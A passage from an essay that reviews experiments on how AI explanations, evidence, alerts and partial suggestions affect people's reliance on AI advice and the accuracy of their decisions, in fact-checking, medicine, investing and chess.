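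Agreement with a recommendation is reliance, though Chen and colleagues describe it as trust. They also say that visible reasoning "crowds out" human knowledge, which overstates the effect. People who saw the long reasoning still gained 15 points from the extra rating, more than four fifths of the gain among people who did not see the long reasoning.

The smaller gain is also ambiguous because it is the difference between a group's accuracy on the second 20 candidates and on the first 20, so a group that starts out more accurate has less room to improve. A group that goes from 62% to 78% gains less than one that goes from 60% to 78%, but both end up equally accurate. Chen and colleagues say that visible reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information, so a higher starting accuracy probably explains part of the smaller gain. The higher agreement rate for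 the second 20 candidates is better evidence that reasoning made people defer too much.

### Do explanations make people feel less responsible?

People may defer to an AI that explains itself because they think it is more competent, or because they feel the decision is no longer entirely theirs. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) investigated both possibilities in *Unveiling the hidden layer* by asking 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000.

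About half of the participants saw only the AI's answer. The rest also saw which features of the car had pushed its estimate up or down. The researchers altered some of the data they fed to the AI so that it was right only half the time. Participants made an initial judgment before seeing the AI's advice. On average, they made 0.6 helpful switches, from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and 1.0 harmful switches, from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

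Afterwards, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. People who found the reasoning clearer also rated the AI as more competent and more responsible, and people who gave higher ratings for competence and responsibility made more harmful switches. Among people who gave similar ratings on those two scales, those who found the reasoning clearer made fewer harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations help people spot bad advice but also encourage them to defer to it.

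This is plausible, but the experiment provides little evidence that explanations caused the deference. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, not how clear, competent or responsible people thought the AI was, and someone who already trusts a system may describe it as clear for that reason. The explanations had weak effects, correlating at 0.097 with seeing the AI as competent, 0.100 with holding it responsible and 0.105 with harmful switches. With 200 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant. The 0.105 correlation amounts to roughly 0.3 extra harmful switches per person over the 12 cars, which could easily be chance.

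### Reasons that helped people catch mistakes

In some experiments, supporting reasons helped people to recognise wrong advice. The most striking result is in Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. Each group of 20 saw something different with the answers:

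| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

To correct a wrong answer, a student had to reject it and choose the right option. Students with the AI's explanations did this most often and also accepted the most right answers. They were the only group to do better than the AI, which scored 60%. The expert explanations came from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, so the study compares old and new explanations on the same kind of question.

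The gain in accuracy was statistically significant despite the small groups. The evidence on corrections is less certain because the paper reports identical test results for corrections and accuracy, and one of them may be a copying error. Even with the best explanations, students left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

Like Fok and Weld's maze, a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the explanation. The students may have caught mistakes because the AI had to give a specific argument they could test, rather than only an answer.

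Written explanations did not help with visual puzzles, in which people had to find the missing picture in a pattern. In a second experiment by Cohen and colleagues, with 20 students per group, those who saw an explanation from Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 84% of the right answers but corrected only 16% of the wrong ones, and were no more accurate than those who saw the answer alone. In a third experiment, 27 students saw the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the answer and was 49% after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

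Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations work poorly for visual puzzles because readers have to translate the words back into shapes. But the experiments also used different models, and ChatGPT-5 may have written better explanations, so these results don't show how much of the contrast comes from the task.

Knowing the subject might also help people find the flaw in an argument. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its standard output, which had little or no explanation.

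The researchers credit the reasoning with helping radiologists correct the AI's errors. However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. It was right in 80% of cases with this reasoning and 75% without it, a difference of one case in 20. A radiologist who copied every diagnosis would gain 5 points from this alone, so better advice could explain much of the improvement. After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage over the standard output was 7.0 points and no longer statistically significant.

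A third group of radiologists saw five possible diagnoses, with reasons for and against each. They did no better than radiologists without AI, which is some evidence against the idea that showing several sides always improves judgment. But this advice was also less accurate, since the top diagnosis was right in only 65% of cases.

The second skin experiment by Xu and colleagues found no evidence that adding explanations to an AI's predictions improves doctors' accuracy. The 153 primary care physicians had to name the condition in each photograph without a list of options. The task was difficult, and unaided they were right only 11.5% of the time. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the published results: accuracy improved by 25.8% with bare predictions and by 17.7% with written explanations. The difference between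 these improvements was not statistically significant.

Explanations made the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right, whereas they made lay people's confidence a worse guide when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues also found that experienced physicians benefited from written explanations whether or not the AI was correct. Medical training is the obvious explanation for the contrast with lay people, but the physicians also had a different and much harder task, so the two experiments cannot establish how much of the contrast is due to expertise. Like the lay participants, the physicians did worse on cases where the AI was wrong if they saw its suggestion before making their own judgment.

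## Evidence without a verdict: fact-checking experiments

If explanations can persuade people to accept a wrong verdict, one remedy is to omit both the explanation and the verdict and show only the source material. Fact-checking is well suited to testing this because there are documents to quote and the correct answer is usually known.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early comparison of Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT explanations as aids to fact-checking. The researchers gave 80 participants claims that people had written to fool fact-checkers, such as that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons (both true). Some participants read ten Wikipedia passages per claim. Others read a short ChatGPT explanation based on the same passages, with a verdict that was right 78% of the time.

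| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 minutes |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% | 1.0 minute |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 minutes |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%). Explanations saved time, but when they were wrong, people did worse than chance. Showing both took the longest and was not significantly better than showing passages alone. Each group had only 16 people, and the model was GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current systems.

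The explanations contained both reasoning and a verdict, so this experiment cannot show which misled people. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated the two.

### An assistant in layers

Jain and colleagues' assistant checks single sentences from a chatbot's answers. The sentences came from real replies by Google's Gemini. In a sample screen about whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, the layers look like this:

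- Search results: the assistant's queries, such as "recommended daily value of vitamin c", with snippets from the pages it found.
- Evidence: a few word-for-word quotations, including one that adults need 40 mg a day and one that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg.
- Reasoning: the separate claims within the sentence, with a short summary of the evidence on each.
- Judgments: a label for each claim and for the whole sentence, in this case "accurate".
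- Confidence: a score, in this case 95%.

To get the confidence score, the researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. The assistant's verdict was the majority verdict among the remaining outputs, and its confidence was the share of them that agreed with that verdict. If 20 of 33 usable outputs rated a sentence accurate, the verdict would be "accurate" with 61% confidence.

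The AI was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while unaided people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident (62% or lower), it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided people. Using the human vote for these 280 sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

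They then looked for the kind of help that would make people more accurate on those 280 sentences. The test was unusual because the assistant was worse at the task than the people it was helping.

### What each layer changed

Jain and colleagues recruited people online and divided them into ten groups. One group had no help, eight saw different selections of layers, and one saw a "debate" with two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts. Everyone could do their own research online. Anyone who saw quotations also saw the search results.

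In this table, "higher" and "lower" mean a statistically significant difference from unaided raters, and "similar" means that there was none:

| Shown to raters | Overall accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% (similar) | Similar | Similar |
| Evidence | 73.3% (higher) | 79.3% (higher) | 64.0% (similar) |
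| Evidence and reasoning | Similar | Higher | Similar |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Similar | Higher | Similar |
| Overall judgment | Similar | Higher | Similar |
| Overall judgment and confidence | Similar | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 69.8% (similar) | 86% (higher) | Lower |
| All layers | Similar | 84% (higher) | Lower |
| Debate | 64.9% (similar) | Similar | Similar |

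Unaided accuracy is 67.3% in the paper's main text and 69.3% in a figure caption, but only 67.3% is consistent with the results for right and wrong verdicts.

Evidence was the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and judgments raised accuracy further when the AI was right, but at a high price. Since the AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, the overall figure of 69.8% implies an accuracy of about 45% when it was wrong:

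(69.8 − 0.605 × 86) / 0.395 ≈ 45

Unaided raters scored 61.5% on the same sentences, so the fuller display cost them about 16 points.

The case for evidence is weaker than it may appear from the table. If evidence made no difference, an advantage this large over no help would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the researchers compared nine displays with the unaided group, which creates roughly a one in three chance that at least one useless display would appear to work. Evidence was significantly better than only two of the other displays, the debate and the judgment with a confidence score. Its lead of 3.5 points over evidence with reasoning and judgments could be due to chance.

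Removing the judgments seemed to make the reasoning safer. Raters who saw reasoning without a judgment still did better than unaided raters when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they were somewhat less accurate than unaided raters, but not significantly so. The displays without a significant drop also included the judgment shown alone. The largest drop among these displays only just missed significance and was nearly as big as the one caused by a judgment with a confidence score. The experiment therefore does not establish that reasoning without a judgment is harmless.

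The strawberry example suggests why it might not be. One summary in the reasoning layer describes the claim as confirmed by multiple sources, which gives away the verdict without a label. The summary of the second claim uses the figure of 58.8 mg per 100 g, but according to another quotation, the usual range for fresh strawberries is 5 to 50 mg. Readers can notice this disagreement only if they read the quotations.

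The debate display did not help raters when the AI was right or hurt them when it was wrong, so they may have ignored it. It contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides. Si and colleagues found a clearer trade-off when they showed ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim. Compared with showing a one-sided explanation, showing both sides raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when that explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when it was right. Showing both sides was no better than showing the passages.

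### Practice and pay

Jain and colleagues also tested whether money would make raters more careful. Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Among these raters, accuracy was 68.9% without help and 72.4% with evidence, but the difference was not significant. Raters who saw evidence, reasoning and judgments still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, so the bonus did not prevent over-reliance.

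In a follow-up, the researchers collected more ratings with evidence and let people from earlier rounds return. Combining these raters' majority votes with the AI's confident verdicts was 91.3% accurate on the full set, compared with 89.3% using the original unaided votes. The 2-point gain may not be due to the evidence alone, because some of the people who saw evidence had also had more practice.

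A later wave made a fairer comparison by testing practised raters with and without help. On the 280 difficult sentences, unaided raters scored 74.1%, slightly better than the earlier, less practised raters had done with evidence. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The display with all layers reduced accuracy to 70.0%, significantly worse than no help. Combining the raters' majority votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave an accuracy on the full set of 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw evidence.

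Practice therefore probably explains much of the earlier 2-point gain. Evidence may help novices find what an experienced fact-checker would have found without it. Every display also slowed these raters down, and search results alone slowed them the most.

### A wrong verdict can come with good evidence

Jain and colleagues point out that their measure of over-reliance is limited because they divided the sentences by whether the assistant's final judgment was right, but did not grade the quotations. The assistant could have found good evidence and drawn the wrong conclusion. For example, if it had found the same figures for strawberries but wrongly labelled the sentence inaccurate, a rater who trusted the quotations would probably have reached the right answer, and would have been right to trust them.

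The finding that evidence did no harm when the AI was wrong could therefore mean either that raters recognised misleading quotations or that the quotations were sound. If they were mostly sound, the result is little guide to how false, irrelevant or selective quotations would affect raters. An AI can also give poor evidence for a correct verdict.

Si and colleagues checked their ten passages and found that they contained everything needed to judge the claim 81.5% of the time. When something was missing, the accuracy of ChatGPT's verdicts fell from 80.4% to 67.6%. People were also less accurate, sometimes by a wide margin, so leaving out the verdict does not protect them from a search that misses needed evidence.

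### Checking facts that an AI has extracted

A more recent experiment tested evidence in a common office task, checking details that an AI has pulled from a document. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, gave 162 people three articles about threatened animals and 15 AI answers about the articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 70% of the answers were right. A wrong answer about a Scottish study that used camera traps might be that the researchers had used drones with thermal cameras.

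One group could search the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched each answer, and a third saw an explanation from a language model. Overall accuracy was 86%, 83% and 81%, with no significant differences. But the groups accepted very different shares of the answers: 71.5% with the article, 64.7% with the paragraphs and 86.5% with explanations.

Together, the acceptance and accuracy rates reveal how people treated right and wrong answers. With 30% of the answers wrong:

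wrong answers accepted = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

For the explanation group, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 60%. The same approach gives approximate figures for the other groups:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Time for a correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 33 seconds |
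| Explanation | 98% | 60% | 25 seconds |

People told right answers from wrong ones about equally well with the article and with the paragraphs. The paragraphs saved time but made people stricter, so they rejected more answers, both wrong and right. Irons and colleagues suggest that this under-reliance may arise when the paragraphs don't contain enough information to confirm an answer.

Explanations also increased trust in the AI's answers. People who saw them rated that trust at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 in the paragraph group and 4.1 in the article group, although all three groups saw answers from the same set. They did not trust the explanations themselves any more than the other groups trusted the paragraphs or the article.

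The instructions probably made the explanations more persuasive, because they told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, the researchers had asked the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes argued against a wrong one anyway.

In an exploratory analysis, all three groups were about equally accurate on simple facts such as a location, but on answers that listed or summarised several points, people with explanations were significantly less accurate than people with the full article. People with paragraphs fell in between, but were not significantly less accurate than those with the article. A few paragraphs may not be enough to check a summary of a whole document.

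### How accurate must the AI be for a verdict to help?

All three experiments used an AI that was wrong fairly often, which favours evidence. As with the written explanations in the skin cancer experiment, the balance depends on how often the AI is right. Evidence alone and a verdict with reasons are equally good when the AI's accuracy is:

break-even accuracy = loss when the AI is wrong / (loss when it is wrong + gain when it is right)

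In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people given explanations did 8 points better than people given passages when ChatGPT was right and 19 points worse when it was wrong. The two groups would therefore do equally well overall if ChatGPT were right 19 / (19 + 8), or about 70%, of the time. The same calculation gives a break-even accuracy of about 74% for Irons and colleagues' explanations and for Jain and colleagues' display of evidence, reasoning and judgments.

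These figures are rough. They assume that people would react the same way to a more accurate AI and that all mistakes are equally serious. Still, they suggest that evidence alone is best where the AI is unreliable, and that a verdict becomes more useful as the AI improves. Jain and colleagues' results also suggest this, since some of the fuller displays did better than evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident.

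A very accurate AI creates a different problem. Across all 1,918 sentences, people with AI help did better than people without it, but no better than the AI alone. If accuracy on an average case is all that matters, accepting the AI's verdict is the best policy in that situation, and evidence is mainly useful for catching the remaining errors.

### What people use when they can see everything

Most products offer users both evidence and a verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI verdict on each of eight claims, with a certainty score and two short documents they could open on the same screen. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw an "explanation" that only repeated the verdict and score. People then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing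 more research.

Participants reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, the explanation in 51.8% and the verdict in 41.1%. The figure for explanations includes the group that had no real explanation, but in the other two groups it was about 60%, still no higher than the figure for evidence. Participants' behaviour mostly matched these reports, as 64% opened both documents for every claim and only three people never opened any. Warren and colleagues contrast this with the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which people followed links to outside sources only 22–28% of the time.

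People used the AI's prediction 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. Explanations made no significant difference to either figure. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence helped people evaluate the AI's output critically, which may be why explanations did not cause over-reliance. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because everyone had access to the documents. Choosing "more research" also had no downside in the experiment, whereas in real work it takes time.

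Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes the same experiment and adds that people followed the AI in 50% of decisions where they reported using the evidence and 64% of those where they did not. The evidence may have made them more sceptical, or they may have read it because they already had doubts. One participant wrote that they had to check because they did not trust the AI. People who trusted the AI less also tended to use the evidence more.

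In pilot sessions, the researchers first asked people to decide whether each claim was true or false, and found that they often read the documents and ignored the AI. To draw attention back to the AI, the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit. Some people apparently saw little need for a verdict from the AI when the documents were short and they had plenty of time.

However, reading the evidence does not always settle whether a claim is true. One claim was that a windmill could run for its whole working life without producing as much energy as it took to build. The AI rated the claim false, and the researchers counted that rating as correct. But according to one of the documents, a badly placed windmill may never repay that energy, while one on a good site could do so within three years. Since the claim is only about what could happen, a careful reader might reasonably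 reject the AI's verdict, and the researchers would record this as a failure to follow good advice.

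## Reasons and prompts without a recommendation in other decisions

Quotations help fact-checkers because a good source often settles the question. But a doctor can't look up which treatment will work for a particular patient, and an investor can't look up which fund will do well. An assistant that withholds its recommendation in these decisions has to offer something other than quotations, such as reasons, arguments on both sides, comments on the user's own plan, or an alert that the decision is important.

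Reasons and prompts given without a recommendation are awkward to test, because people have no recommendation to accept or reject. Either this kind of help fails to build appropriate reliance, or reliance is the wrong measure for it.

### What to measure when there is nothing to follow

When an assistant gives reasons or prompts without a recommendation, it makes more sense to measure whether people decide better than they would unaided, how long they take, what they learn, and how much harm they suffer when the help is misleading. Over-reliance is mostly the wrong measure here. An assistant that never recommends anything cannot cause over-reliance in the strict sense, so the lack of it does not show that the assistant helps.

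The exception is help that implies an answer. Suppose someone asks which of two meals contains more fat, and the assistant replies only that avocados are a significant source of fat. If one meal contains avocado, the reply implies that this meal has more fat. Researchers could still count how often people adopt an implied answer that is wrong.

Even when there is a recommendation, agreeing with it is not always reliance, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, make unusually clear. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by crediting the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". The AI labelled each piece of praise as effective or not, and was right 80% of the time. Averaged over both groups, the results were:

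| Shown with the praise | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76% | 53% | 71% |
| Label | 83% | 71% | 72% |
| Label and written reasons | 86% | 77% | 74% |

People made the same mistakes as the AI 53% of the time even without seeing its answers. Seeing the label raised this figure by 18 points, and the written reasons added only about a third as much. This is an argument for withholding the label, but the experiment cannot show the effect of reasons alone because everyone who saw them also saw a label.

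Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, argue that researchers should look beyond reliance and study how each piece of information from an AI affects a person's thinking. They asked 25 doctors to think aloud while deciding how to treat patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On one screen, a doctor could select a treatment plan and see how similar patients had fared with it and how often other doctors had chosen it. Doctors used such information to resolve contradictions, consider alternatives or settle on a plan.

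This describes experts' use of software better than "accept or reject" does. But it doesn't measure decision quality, since a doctor could find information helpful and make a worse decision because of it. Sivaraman and colleagues traced the doctors' reasoning and did not score their decisions as right or wrong. Scoring would have been difficult because nobody can be sure at the time which sepsis treatment is best for a given patient.

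### Reasons alone in nutrition decisions

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports the best-known test of reasons without a recommendation. It was partly inspired by earlier research on navigation aids, in which people who saw their position on a map without turn arrows reached their destinations just as well as people with arrows, and learned more about the route.

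Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question tested a single fact, such as that soy beans contain more protein than most beans, and each fact came up in three questions. Participants answered one without help, one with the help the researchers had assigned to that fact, and a final one without help to show what they had learned.

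The researchers measured improvement as a share of the room available:

gain = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

Someone who goes from 50% to 70% has improved by 0.2 out of a possible 0.5, which is a gain of 0.4. If the score falls, the formula divides the drop by the first score instead.

Each of the three experiments tested a different form of AI help. All three also included two comparison conditions without AI, in which people answered and then learned whether they were right. Only one of these conditions included an explanation.

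| AI help | Gain with the help | Gain afterwards | Gain afterwards, right/wrong feedback only | Gain afterwards, feedback with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation alone | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

People made better decisions while they had any of the three forms of AI help, but only the explanation without a recommendation produced significantly more learning than simple right/wrong feedback. The result held up when the researchers repeated the third experiment with 270 new participants. Most findings in this field have not been shown to replicate.

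Gajos and Mamykina think that people who had to work out the answer themselves processed the explanation more deeply. The results fit this, but explanations with and without a recommendation were tested in separate experiments. The screens also differed. Green arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended answer otherwise, so people who saw only the explanation may have learned more partly because the arrows drew their attention to it.

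People learned about as much when they answered first and then got feedback with an explanation as they did from explanations alone. But those who answered first and then got the AI's recommendation with the same explanation learned nothing extra. Perhaps people pay closer attention to being told whether their own answer was right than to optional advice. Outside a quiz, an adviser can rarely say straight away whether a decision was right, so explanations alone may be more practical.

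The AI in these experiments was always right, so participants never had a wrong explanation to detect, and the results don't show whether people over-rely on implied answers. Someone who knows little about beans could not tell that the statement "soy beans are low in protein" is false, whether or not a recommendation came with it.

Explanations alone also taught more to people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition. Their learning gain was 0.388, compared with 0.255 for everyone else. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) later trained software to choose among four kinds of help for each decision, including explanations alone and advice on request (*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*). They tested it on exercise recommendations, with 316 people in one experiment and 964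 in another. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more from the version trained to maximise learning than from the version trained to maximise accuracy. The researchers found no such advantage for other participants or in the second experiment, which they attribute partly to a shortage of methods that reliably teach people.

### Evidence for and against each option

An explanation that implies one answer is close to a recommendation. In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a more radical change, called "evaluative AI". *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) describes it as a system that points out the most likely options and gives evidence for and against each, without recommending one. The user decides which options to examine and when. "Evidence" here means any consideration for or against an option, not just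 source documents.

Suppose a patient comes in with a swollen, painful calf. A conventional system might say "probably a blood clot" and list its reasons. With an evaluative system, the consultation could go like this:

1. The doctor enters the symptoms and history, and the system shows two likely causes, a blood clot and a torn muscle.
2. The doctor suspects a torn muscle and asks for the evidence in favour. The system notes that the pain began during a run.
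3. The doctor asks for the evidence against. The system notes that the whole lower leg is swollen, which is less typical of a small tear.
4. The doctor turns to the blood clot. A ten-hour flight three days earlier counts in favour of it, and the absence of any previous clots counts slightly against.
5. The doctor decides that a clot is too dangerous to leave open and orders an ultrasound scan.

The doctor began with a hunch, as people usually do, and the system helped test it. With a conventional system, the doctor would have had to work backwards from the AI's conclusion and might never have asked what evidence there was against it. Miller intended his approach for fairly important, infrequent decisions, where a person has time to do this.

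Kornowicz tested one part of the idea, giving evidence for and against, with 375 people in Germany. Participants saw 20 facts about each of four people, such as age, education and part-time work. They then estimated the probability that each person's net income was above the median. The AI was a simple statistical model, and its evidence was the facts that had raised or lowered its own estimate. For example, a university degree might count as evidence for a high income, and part-time work as evidence against it.

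The Brier score measures the accuracy of such estimates. For each person, it takes the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the income was above the median and 0 if it was not:

Brier score = average of (estimate − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. An estimate of 80% scores 0.04 if the person earns more than the median and 0.64 if not. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £6 for a low score.

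| Shown to participants | Average Brier score | Time per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| AI's estimate | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| AI's estimate and evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so the poor average for evaluative AI may be due to chance. All three groups with evidence took significantly longer than people with no help or with the AI's estimate alone, with no detectable improvement in accuracy.

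Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group opened the evidence on both sides for all four cases. Buçinca and colleagues found something similar in their exercise task, where people low in need for cognition were unlikely to request help when it was available only on request. Designs that rely on curiosity will therefore be least useful to people who are not very curious.

This is a weak test of Miller's proposal. Each person made only four estimates, so the scores are noisy, and guessing a stranger's income is an unimportant task that most people don't know how to do. With only two possible answers, there was also no need for the system to narrow down the options, which is one of the more useful things it could do for a doctor. The AI was not much better than the participants either, and 44% of people working without help beat it.

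An earlier test by Le and colleagues had a better result. According to Kornowicz, participants in that test classified house prices as low, medium or high, and made better decisions with evidence about each option than with a recommendation or an explanation alone, without taking longer. Le's system showed some evidence by default, whereas Kornowicz's participants had to click to see it. One favourable result and one null result, on different tasks, are not enough to show whether evaluative AI works.

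### Help that builds on the user's own thinking

Even an evaluative system partly determines what the user considers, because it selects the options. An assistant can instead support whatever the user is already doing. Zhang and colleagues tried this with airline pilots choosing where to divert a flight. According to a summary in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the pilots had little trouble interpreting information about airports, and their main difficulty was combining it from several sources. So the assistant showed relevant information at a glance and highlighted constraints at nearby airports.

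Pilots accepted this continuous support more readily than a system that recommended an airport, and they over-relied on it less. They decided faster when they had both the support and a recommendation. That makes sense, since a pilot who already knows the constraints at each airport can check a recommendation quickly.

Reicherts and colleagues applied the same principle to written reasoning. They built two assistants for a simulated investment platform with 31 funds. One, RecommendAI, suggested funds to buy or sell when users pressed a button. The other, ExtendAI, asked users to write down their plan and their reasons, then returned the text with comments inserted in bold. For example, when one participant intended to buy only one of two health-related funds, ExtendAI pointed out that the funds had different focuses and could complement each other.

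The 21 participants, most of whom had invested in such funds before, managed money for an imaginary, cautious 40-year-old. They first built a portfolio alone and then revised it twice, once with each assistant.

| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds examined, out of 31 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Average increase in countries held | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Confident before seeing the result | 18 people | 14 people |
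| Satisfied after seeing the result | 9 people | 14 people |
| Preferred this assistant | 11 people | 10 people |

People took twice as long with ExtendAI as with RecommendAI, mainly because they spent more than eight minutes writing their plans. With ExtendAI they also examined more funds and spread their money over slightly more countries, but RecommendAI did slightly more to balance their holdings across industries. The study was exploratory and included no significance tests, and with 21 people these small differences in diversification could easily be due to chance.

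Only 9 of 21 people were satisfied with how their investments turned out, so half of those who felt confident with RecommendAI's help were not satisfied. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that this gap between confidence and satisfaction may be a form of over-reliance. It could also reflect how responsible people felt for the decision, since they may find it easier to be dissatisfied with a loss when they can blame the software. The researchers invented the prices in the simulation, so satisfaction partly reflects how those prices moved.

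Building on a person's own reasoning can also entrench a bad plan, a drawback that recommendations largely avoid. One participant admitted to "looking for sentences confirming my strategy". People who had already thought a lot about their plans tended to keep them, while those still deciding benefited more from the comments. Such help may therefore work best before the user has finished thinking, which is also when a recommendation would cut that thinking short the most.

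The even split in preferences shows that people want different things from an adviser. Dalal and Bonaccio (2010), in *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?*, studied this with human advice. They distinguished recommending an option, recommending against one, giving information about the options, and suggesting how to make the decision. People tended to like information best, and it leaves the choice to them. They don't necessarily decide better with it, and they may feel differently about being told what to do by software than by a colleague.

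### An alert or a move

At a minimum, an assistant can tell a person that a decision is important. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues call this an attention signal, as opposed to an action signal, which tells the person what to do. A hospital system might send the alert "something's wrong, take a look", or it might name a diagnosis and treatment.

One experiment compared two kinds of software help in full games of chess, with about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, the software revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it flagged the same moments without suggesting a move, and some games had no help. Das and Chernova's chess experiment had no flag-only condition, since everyone who got help saw the recommended move.

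Both signals were better than no help. Action signals, which show the player the move, improved the immediate move most, but players then made more mistakes on the following moves and took longer to decide. Attention signals improved the immediate move less and the following moves more. They gave strong players over 70% of the benefit of action signals, while weaker players often needed to see the move.

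Poulidis and colleagues think that action signals interrupted players' train of thought and reduced their effort, which left them unprepared for what came next. Another possible explanation is that the recommended moves led players into positions they would never have chosen and did not understand, however hard they thought. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that a strong engine's best move assumes the best play afterwards, which a human may not manage.

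Both explanations could be true at once, but they call for different remedies. If players stop thinking, flags are better than recommended moves. If the problem is the position, the software could keep recommending moves but choose ones the player can follow up, or add a reason that describes the plan.

An attention signal is also quite informative in chess, because players aren't normally told when a position contains something worth finding, and a strong player who is told will often find it. A flag on a bank transaction may leave the investigator with much more work. Alerts can also be wrong. Sivaraman and colleagues note that hospital staff often complain about software that flags irrelevant cases or patients they are already worried about. And if the software usually flags the important decisions, people may relax when there is no flag, which would be a kind of over-reliance even without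 a recommendation.

### Two answers instead of one

Showing two likely answers seems like a compromise, because the user gets concrete suggestions but still has to choose. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions on which the language model GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The questions ranged from graduate-level science to judging whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. People saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and could give a different answer.

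On 122 test questions, majority votes were right 38.3% of the time with this help and 28.4% without it. The AI alone scored 37.7%, less than one question below the majority votes with help.

Most of the improvement came from questions that the AI had answered correctly. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on those questions and by 5.3 points on the rest, which was not a significant gain. Since the AI was right on 37.7% of the questions, the two parts add up like this:

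0.377 × 17.4 + 0.623 × 5.3 ≈ 6.6 + 3.3 = 9.9 points

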